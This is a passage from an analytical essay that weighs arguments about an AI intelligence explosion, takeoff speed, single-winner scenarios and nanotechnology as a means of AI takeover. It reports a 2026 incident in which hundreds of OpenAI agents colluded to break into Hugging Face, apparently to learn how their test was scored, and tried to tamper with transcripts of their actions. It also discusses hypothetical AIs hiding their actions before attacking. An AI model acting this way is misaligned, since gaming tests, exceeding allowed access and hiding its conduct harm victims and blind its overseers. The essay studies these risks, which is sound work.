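| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | about 2 months |

An *r* below 1 still allows endless progress at an ever slower pace, whereas total progress in Walsh's example has a ceiling. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and the formula implies infinitely many of them in a finite time, about 29 months in the last row of the table. No real system could do this, so the formula must fail before then. Walsh had complained that most advocates of a "singularity" described only exponential growth, which has no singular point in the mathematical sense, but the curve does have one when *r* is above 1.

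*r* plays much the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor, but researchers can at least try to estimate *r* for AI.

In their supplement, Chan and colleagues use a more general equation for the rate of software progress, d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *A* is software quality and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at a given moment, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Then *r* equals *λ*/*β*, and each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. The simpler formula is the special case in which *λ* is 1. In both versions progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, but in the general version how fast it accelerates also depends on *λ*.

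### What the estimates of *r* are worth

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation, a constant *r*, and no other bottleneck.

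These numbers are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress slows down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some software improvements work well only on large computers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on hardware. Chan and colleagues say this would make the true *r* lower than the estimates when the stock of computers is fixed.

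The average *λ* of 1.40 looks suspicious for a related reason. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. Growth in computing power over the same years could explain the high value. Setting *λ* to 1 and keeping *r* the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast. The timing therefore depends less on *λ* than on whether *r* is above 1.

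Some of the errors could instead make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. A smarter system might also be worth more than the equivalent number of extra copies of a weaker one.

Davis's objection to treating intelligence as one-dimensional applies here too. Chan and colleagues admit that they don't know how to combine two kinds of software progress, one that lets existing systems run on less compute and another that lets more capable systems be trained with less compute. The first directly increases the number of AI researchers that can be run. Existing estimates of *r* measure the second, and converting that into a number of researchers requires an assumption they call potentially questionable. Walsh made a similar point in 2016, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight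 line on a logarithmic scale.

Diminishing returns were a strong reason for doubt in 2016, when nobody had tried to measure them for AI in this way. They are still a reason for doubt, but the central estimates now point to acceleration, so a critic who relies on diminishing returns has to argue that *r* is below 1. That argument could reasonably start with the years of growing computing power.

Walsh's two remaining arguments are that physics limits any machine and that some mathematical problems are too hard for any amount of exponential improvement. Both are true, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1. But nobody knows where the limits lie, and Walsh saw no reason to think they were either close to human intelligence or far beyond it. Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist who replied to all six of Walsh's arguments, reached similar conclusions overall but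 thought a runaway more likely than Walsh did.

### Computing power, data and time

Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when it ran short of something in the Middle Ages. Yet elsewhere in the same reply, he guessed that bottlenecks could have a large effect. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, he thought, progress might speed up only about fifty-fold, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Processors a thousand times faster, with the same researchers, might speed it up at most five-fold.

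The biggest unsettled question is to what extent a lack of computing power would limit an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas for better AI by running experiments, and a larger workforce sharing the same computers has less computing power for each idea. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's analysis suggests that software progress alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also make the training runs larger.

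It is unclear whether the experiments need to grow that way. A technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one, which suggests that they do. But researchers have found regular patterns that let them predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce might improve these predictions. The companies hold most of the figures that could settle the matter. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. In Field and colleagues' interviews, computing power was the most frequently mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews, compared with five for data.

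A shortage of data could also hold the loop back. According to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite, the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies have made up some of the shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a system can change some code, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology much less well because experiments are slow and give noisy results.

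LeCun's best-known objection is that most human knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world and has little to do with language. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces the interview in which he explained this. If he is right, systems trained mainly on text will lack much of what people know. That would seriously handicap a system that had to run a factory or a hospital, but it would matter less for software research, most of which happens inside computers. His objection is therefore weaker against the claim that the feedback loop could start than against the claim that it would quickly produce superhuman ability at everything.

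Training time may slow an intelligence explosion. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and nobody can use the new model until its run finishes. Developers can avoid part of the wait by improving an existing model, but there is no direct evidence on how far they could go this way. Tasks that resist automation may also slow an explosion. Theoretical work shows that one could still happen if AI takes over the other tasks in both software and hardware research quickly enough, but nobody has measured which tasks will resist automation.

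Chollet's general point about bottlenecks has held up better than the rest of his essay. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but they list most of these bottlenecks themselves and say that automation has not yet raised productivity as much as an explosion would require.

### Could people respond in time?

Brooks thought that people vastly overestimate how fast AI changes the world. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complained of hysteria about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. In a version for *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he found that no robots were yet doing one group of jobs that forecasters expected to disappear. He listed the Singularity among the things people feared because of such mistaken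 predictions. According to Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he thought that researchers wrongly imagined the world was already digital, and that almost every innovation in robotics and AI takes far longer to spread than they expect.

This is good evidence about robots, and it gives some reason to think that people would have time to adapt to superhuman AI in the physical world. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a company that improves its research software can start using the new version almost immediately, without selling it or installing it in a factory. Brooks also liked to quote the futurist Roy Amara's remark, which he discussed in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The second half of that remark counts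 against expecting AI to have little effect.

Davis doubted that great intelligence would bring great power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not rule over them. Bensinger replied that a machine could be a million times faster than a brain, which is very different from the gap between two mammals.

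Davis also thought control was mostly a matter of sensible engineering. He wanted people to run power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs, and to put an off switch in every advanced machine where the machine can't reach it. He suggested a small grenade for those who wanted something more dramatic. But an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, according to Chan and colleagues, and transcripts are one of the main ways people find out that something is wrong.

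LeCun expects people to make AI safe the way they made cars and aeroplanes safe, by building it, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. The EA Forum version of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing today's worries about superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. Learning from accidents is a reasonable way to manage most technologies, but it requires time between versions, and an intelligence explosion would remove that time. LeCun's confidence in gradual improvement therefore depends on his reasons for rejecting the earlier premises.

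Davis, a computer scientist, panned Bostrom's book and joked about grenades, but he did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human-level intelligence, a stricter policy than many of Bostrom's admirers wanted. He thought such rules would not be necessary for a long time.

### Arguments and ridicule

The most famous dismissal of AI risk is Andrew Ng's 2015 joke that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had been a member of the AAAI panel and was then chief scientist at Baidu. He was arguing that the problem is too distant to be worth anyone's effort now, but he challenged none of the five premises. LeCun's turbojet comparison is similar, though he adds a reason to think the problem will be manageable when it comes. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) gave the standard reply that safety methods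 might take even longer to develop than the AI that needs them.

Yampolskiy also listed insults that sceptics had aimed at worries about AI, including "crypto-religious", "luddite" and "mental masturbation". The longest run of them, which includes "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse", comes from a writer he describes as a web developer. Other entries come from psychologists and public intellectuals. The list is good evidence that educated people mocked the subject, but not that machine learning researchers in particular did. Yampolskiy himself called some sceptics deniers, compared them to people who deny climate change, and suggested that AI researchers' salaries made it hard for them to judge the risk fairly.

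Chollet complained on Twitter about people who answered arguments with nothing but insults. Yudkowsky quoted the complaint at the start of his reply and said that Chollet's essay deserved better. The reply was long and sometimes sarcastic, but it addressed nearly every claim in the essay.

Walsh tried to explain why such exchanges were rare. People had debated the singularity more outside mainstream AI than inside it, he wrote, partly because many of its advocates came from elsewhere and partly because it had become associated with life extension and transhumanism. He thought this was unfortunate because it distracted people from the important question of whether machines could improve themselves exponentially. Walsh himself thought they probably could not, so he had no reason to make excuses for the idea. His remark is one person's impression, but it is some of the best evidence from within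 AI that the argument's associations made researchers less willing to consider it.

### What the critics said later

Chollet has changed his view of what AI systems can do. In January 2025 he wrote that a system able to pass ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test he had designed, showed some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems and no longer relied only on memorised skills. He added that passing the test said little about how close a system was to human intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted this on his weblog, also quoted Chollet's May 2024 remark that generating a hundred times more papers with language models would slow science down. That remark is consistent with Chollet's 2017 argument that extra intelligence runs into bottlenecks elsewhere.

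Brooks has largely kept his position. In January 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted him as saying that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Since then, AI has come to write a much larger share of the code at the companies that build it, although they still employ thousands of researchers. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a review of his own predictions, includes a section on developments that surprised him and that he had missed eight years earlier.

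LeCun's objection has become more specific. In April, Brown University (2026) reported his view that large language models are essentially a dead end, and that AI needs "world models", systems that learn from images, video and other data to predict the results of their own actions. He said that an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars was counting on language models to reach human-level ability. The dispute is now mainly about the first premise, and about one kind of AI system. If LeCun is right, an intelligence explosion will require a different kind of AI. Researchers could find it much sooner if language models turn out to be good enough at research to help.

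## Takeoff speed and the idea that one system wins

AI systems could learn to do AI research, and do it faster and faster, without one of them pulling far ahead and winning. The overnight story combines fast progress, a sudden break from the previous trend, and a lead that lets one actor dominate the rest. People who take AI risk seriously have argued for years about which of these to expect.

### Speed, jumps and leads

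Progress can be fast without a sudden jump or a single winner. Computer chips improved quickly for decades, but along a steady curve, and many companies shared in the improvement.

Powered flight was a sudden jump in progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on LessWrong, attributes this to the few steps between not flying and flying, and to the fact that hardly anyone was working on the problem, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. But their first flight lasted twelve seconds, aeroplanes took years to become very useful, and other people were soon flying too.

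A lead can also build up slowly. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, the faster-growing economy is about 19 times as large after 300 years.

The post's other example of a jump is the atomic bomb, which doesn't work until many separate inventions are in place. The Wrights leapt ahead because nobody else was trying, but AI attracts far too much money for that to happen. A jump in AI would therefore need a threshold like the bomb's, where ability stays modest until the last piece arrives.

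Self-improvement alone does not create that threshold. AI that helps a little with research speeds it up a little, and better AI speeds it up more. Even when *r* is above 1, doubling times shorten smoothly. A jump would require AI to go abruptly from being of little use in research to running the whole research process.

### Could a small team run away from everyone else?

The economist Robin Hanson argued about this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. "Foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

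Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor studying the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to succeed at it.

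Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that to be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

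Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve its own abilities. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's researchers had the same brains at the end of the project as at the beginning, and AI that replaced researchers would remove that limit. Such AI would still need thousands of small insights, though it might find them faster.

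Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when whoever takes a resource first can easily defend it. They shrink when information leaks and competitors share standards or buy from one another. He noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added that AI projects with different values, each hoping to succeed first, would share less than Engelbart had shared with his fellow scientists.

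Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for.

### A "slow" takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, revived the case for gradual change in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so slightly worse AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He expected the slightly worse AI to transform the world almost as much, so that the world would already be in upheaval, probably for years, when the most powerful systems arrived. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

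Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, so "slow" is a misleading name.

Tom Davidson made a similar forecast in more detail in a report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

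In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote out his objections to the essay as he read it, then argued with Christiano directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), in a series of conversations. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that an AI with 95 per cent of the necessary technology might not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the speed. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait, while one that could hide everything might attack.

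He also doubted that there would be much warning from the economy, because regulations would keep AI out of many industries. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what chimpanzees show about AI. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small change in design, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano thought this was weak evidence about AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence isn't general, and that a small change in an AI's design might likewise make it general. He granted that the training behind systems like GPT-3 followed a somewhat more gradual path than evolution had.

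Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical step can have an enormous effect, but not that AI will work this way. Christiano had not ruled this out, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In an interview quoted in the LessWrong post, he also said people working on AI safety roughly agreed that progress would probably have exploded by the time AI reached human level. They mostly disagreed about the years before that.

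Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) tried to test their views against new machine learning results. In October, Yudkowsky thought one result very slightly favored Christiano's view. In November, he thought that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, refuted Christiano's view as applied to the frontier of current AI, if the result was true. It is hard to tell which view such results support, because a new method can do much better on one set of games while AI as a whole stays on trend.

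### Many services instead of one mind

A different challenge came from Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his writing on molecular nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but denied that it had to happen inside one agent, a system that pursues its own goals. In his model, many specialised systems would each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some of those tasks would be steps in building better AI, so the collection would improve without any single program rewriting itself.

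In Drexler's model, if someone later built the self-modifying agent of the classic story, it would have no decisive lead because superintelligent services would already exist. Drexler also argued that a group of agents is not equivalent to one big agent, and that collusion between systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He warned, however, that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

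*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post whose author had discussed the model with Drexler several times, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One difficulty is that people will pay for an agent that can pursue an open-ended goal, such as earning money, with little supervision. Drexler thought general agents offered no compelling advantage over a collection of services, but an agent's owner might find it more convenient.

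Four years later, Drexler looked back on the report in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought its model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had turned out very unlike anything he had anticipated. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, which is much closer to Drexler's picture than to a lone program editing its own code. But those teams consist of agents, and the companies are competing to make them more independent.

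### What DeepMind's safety researchers accepted

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 claims about why artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was likely to be lethal. AGI usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous verdicts on the claims from eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They worked full time on AI safety, so they are a poor sample of machine learning researchers in general, but their verdicts show which parts of the single-system story even sympathetic experts rejected.

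They mostly agreed that AI would not stop at human ability and that a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals could easily take over. One of them agreed strongly with the first point and thought it might be a major disagreement with the wider machine learning community.

They disagreed most with the idea of a "pivotal act", in which a small group uses its own AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. This is a version of the story in which one system wins, except that the winner is friendly. Several of them thought people could end the danger through cooperation and regulation, perhaps with help from more limited AI. One wrote that most of the world would probably support not building a tremendously ambitious AGI, so the responsibility would not fall on a tiny group.

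Respondents disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky had claimed that rapid gains in ability were likely and might break many safety measures at once. One respondent agreed and expected AI development to get "very crazy very fast" once systems were near human level. Another mostly agreed but added that "fast need not imply discontinuous". A third doubted that gains would be fast. The team listed whether capabilities would increase smoothly as one of the main questions behind their disagreements.

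The ratings are imprecise because people often agreed with a claim as stated but not with what Yudkowsky thought followed from it. The team regretted not scoring the two separately.

### Why a hidden leap looked foreign

Machine learning researchers had a more practical reason to find the overnight story strange. Since the early 2010s they have made much of their progress by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. The improvement is fairly predictable, and a major training run takes months and fills data centres. During training, an algorithm improves the network by adjusting its internal numbers, without the network having to read or rewrite its own code.

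To machine learning researchers, a program that becomes superhuman overnight sounds like a different technology from the one they work on. It would have to use enormous computing power without anyone noticing, and gain in hours what normally takes months of training. The classic story also dates from a period when many people imagined AI as a clever piece of code that a small group might write. Few researchers now expect the next big advance to come from such a program.

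But experience with scaling can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers were sceptical before most of it happened. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied. The median estimate among those 29 was a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years after AI could do most human jobs, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty years.

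Smooth progress also does not rule out sudden consequences. A model can improve steadily on average and still cross an important threshold, such as becoming able to break into a well-defended computer network. This is the sensible part of Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano.

The secret development in the old story has also become easier to believe, although it would now happen in a company's data centre. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it.

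### The record to 2026

So far, progress has been fast and fairly steady, and it has sped up without a sudden jump. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

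Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The highest score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the rate Epoch had already measured since 2024.

These figures favour Christiano and the gradualists on the period so far. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, which is when even Christiano expects an explosion. World output hasn't doubled within four years or within one, so neither side has won by his definition. The measurements may also fail when they are needed most. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, a level the best system had already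 reached.

The leading companies are also close together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first in its index (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). Hanson's list helps explain this, since companies publish some of their methods, buy chips from the same suppliers and hire one another's staff. But the ranking covers only released models, and a company could have a better one that it has not released.

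A small gap between companies could also matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If one company stays three months behind another while progress becomes ten times faster, the delay would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace. This could happen without either company making a sudden jump.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real event to the takeover part of the story. METR (August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how their test was scored. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

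This supports some of Yudkowsky's fears. Agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to cooperate, and their operator took a week to identify them. The incident also counts against Drexler's confidence that people can easily disrupt collusion. But all the agents came from one company, so it is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would work together.

The attack gives much less support to the idea of one system winning. Hundreds of agents took part while hundreds of others did not, and those that did weren't improving themselves and had no decisive lead over anyone. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI, which operated the agents, traced it to them. The agents caused serious trouble even though they were nowhere near powerful enough to take over, and people could be alarmed by them without believing in a fast takeoff.

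## Nanotechnology as the means of takeover

An AI that is smarter than everyone still needs a way to defeat the people who control the power stations, factories and armies. In the story of an overnight takeoff, it uses molecular nanotechnology. Chemists and physicists had argued about this technology for years before most AI researchers encountered it as a danger from AI.

### Drexler's machines

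Eric Drexler set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He started from a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that build smaller factories and, eventually, machines that put every atom of a product in its place. Drexler called his version of these machines "assemblers". In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, but an assembler would hold reactive molecules in position so that they joined where the designer wanted. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis.

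Drexler expected assemblers to bring manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* by the magazine editor Rudy Baum (2003). A chapter of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, called "Engines of Destruction", also named "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as threats to life on Earth. The pairing of AI with nanotechnology is therefore as old as the popular idea of nanotechnology. Drexler was affiliated with MIT's AI laboratory at the time.

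*Nanosystems* (1992), based on Drexler's doctoral thesis, set out the engineering behind the idea. It described desktop factories in which computers, conveyors and tiny positioning devices assembled small parts into larger ones. Drexler expected these factories to be enormously productive because their moving parts were so small. A part a millionth of the size, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement a million times as often, so a factory of such parts could process a million times as much material for its weight. If the factory could also build a copy of itself, and every copy did the same, thirty rounds of copying would turn one factory into about a billion.

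### The quarrel with Smalley

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had led him into nanotechnology. But in 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book from Drexler's side of the dispute, answers that these are objections to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication.

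Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, work without them. Baum's magazine, *Chemical & Engineering News*, printed the letter in December 2003 with three more letters. Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines were dry, he asked, what would guide the molecules? Drexler answered that machinery would guide them by position, bringing two molecules together repeatedly at the same angle and keeping others away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

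He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

Smalley did not clearly win the scientific argument. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who was sceptical of Drexler's plans, thought Smalley had raised some important criticisms but misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. In a 2004 letter, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion but none who would endorse Smalley's argument that controlled chemistry needs water.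 Smalley's objection about the short list was better, because only experiments could answer it.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that an official American review in 2006 had found no fundamental problem in *Nanosystems*, but also that such analysis could not be conclusive. He said there had been pressure to prevent the review and then to make its conclusion negative, though he was a party to this bitter dispute. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

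### Grey goo

The public knew Drexler's idea mainly through "grey goo", his name for machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about the dangers of nanotechnology in a widely read magazine essay in 2000, and Michael Crichton wrote about them in his 2002 novel *Prey*.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had described the grey goo scenario as a worst case because he feared the public would be too excited by the benefits of nanotechnology to think about the risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the popular picture of the technology. By 2004 he considered the scenario obsolete, since factories that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, and nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway self-copying machine would require.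 He worried more about what people would deliberately do with the technology.

Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the dangers. But he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had started sooner to describe a desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet that would be no more mobile than a printer. He regretted that a vivid example had displaced the claim it was meant to illustrate. Advocates of AI safety later had much the same argument about their own stories.

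Scientists also had practical reasons to distance themselves from Drexler's ideas. Researchers in many unrelated fields had started to call their work nanotechnology, and Smalley, a leading advocate of a national research programme, feared that talk of dangers would reduce public support for it. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that the politicians who backed this research believed they were investing in Drexler's version.

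Some dismissals went further than the criticism behind them. In *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones thought grey goo "probably wide of the mark" but believed that a more radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits. When *IEEE Spectrum* published his article on medical nanobots in 2008, the magazine wrote on its contents page that such robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, pointed out that the article's own subtitle described them only as "more bio than bot". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had continued Drexler's work, replied to Jones in a letter included in the Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called his points well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers".

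AI researchers could know that the machines were doubted without having read any of this, because a Nobel laureate had called them impossible and a thriller writer had made them famous. Anyone who included them in a story about AI was asking listeners to accept two disputed technologies at once.

### Yudkowsky's example as a lower bound

Yudkowsky had believed in molecular nanotechnology since before the quarrel with Smalley, and in 1999 he guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. In *AGI Ruin* he used it to illustrate how an AI could defeat humanity. His scenario follows the outline of the classic story, except that the first molecular machines are made of proteins. These build tougher, "diamondoid" machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

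Yudkowsky presented this as a "lower-bound model", not a forecast. He reasoned that people had already analysed a technology that physics appears to allow and that would be enough to defeat humanity, so a mind far better than ours could do at least that much, and might well find something better that we can't imagine. He chose nanotechnology because he thought the existing analysis was fairly detailed.

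The lower-bound defence answers the objection that an AI would probably do something else, but it is weaker against doubts that the machines could work. Wrong details in an illustration do little harm to the general point, whereas if the machines are impossible, they can't be evidence of the least that a superior mind could do. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether Drexler was right.

The example assumes that stiff, self-copying machines are physically possible outside a controlled factory, and that soft protein machinery can build the first of them. It also assumes that the AI can predict its designs' behavior well enough to choose good ones, and that it can get from design to working machine with so few failed attempts that nobody notices and stops it.

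### What AlphaFold showed

On computation, AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, supported Yudkowsky's case. Cells make proteins as long chains that fold into particular shapes, and critics had asked him how even a superintelligence could work out those shapes without planet-sized computers. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy on ordinary computing equipment, and Yudkowsky noted drily that he heard the objection less often after it appeared.

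AlphaFold weakened one objection to the first stage of the story but did not make the later stages more plausible. It learned regularities from examples, so critics had been wrong to think that predicting a protein's shape required simulating the physics atom by atom. An AI might find similar shortcuts elsewhere in chemistry. But AlphaFold's examples came from decades of laboratory work measuring the shapes of a very large number of natural proteins. No comparable collection exists for diamondoid machinery, because nobody has built any. Designing a new machine out of proteins is also much harder than predicting a protein's shape, and making that machine assemble something in diamond is harder still.

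### What the laboratories had built

In September 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal found that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seemed to have come from a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and did not appear in the scientific literature (titotal, 2023, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*). But scientists had worked on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, mostly in the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. Its members planned a machine that might fit on a desk and turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into precise diamondoid products (Nanofactory Collaboration, *What is a Nanofactory?*). They hoped to master the basic reactions, assemble complex structures and run the process in parallel by 2023, and to have factories on the market by 2030.

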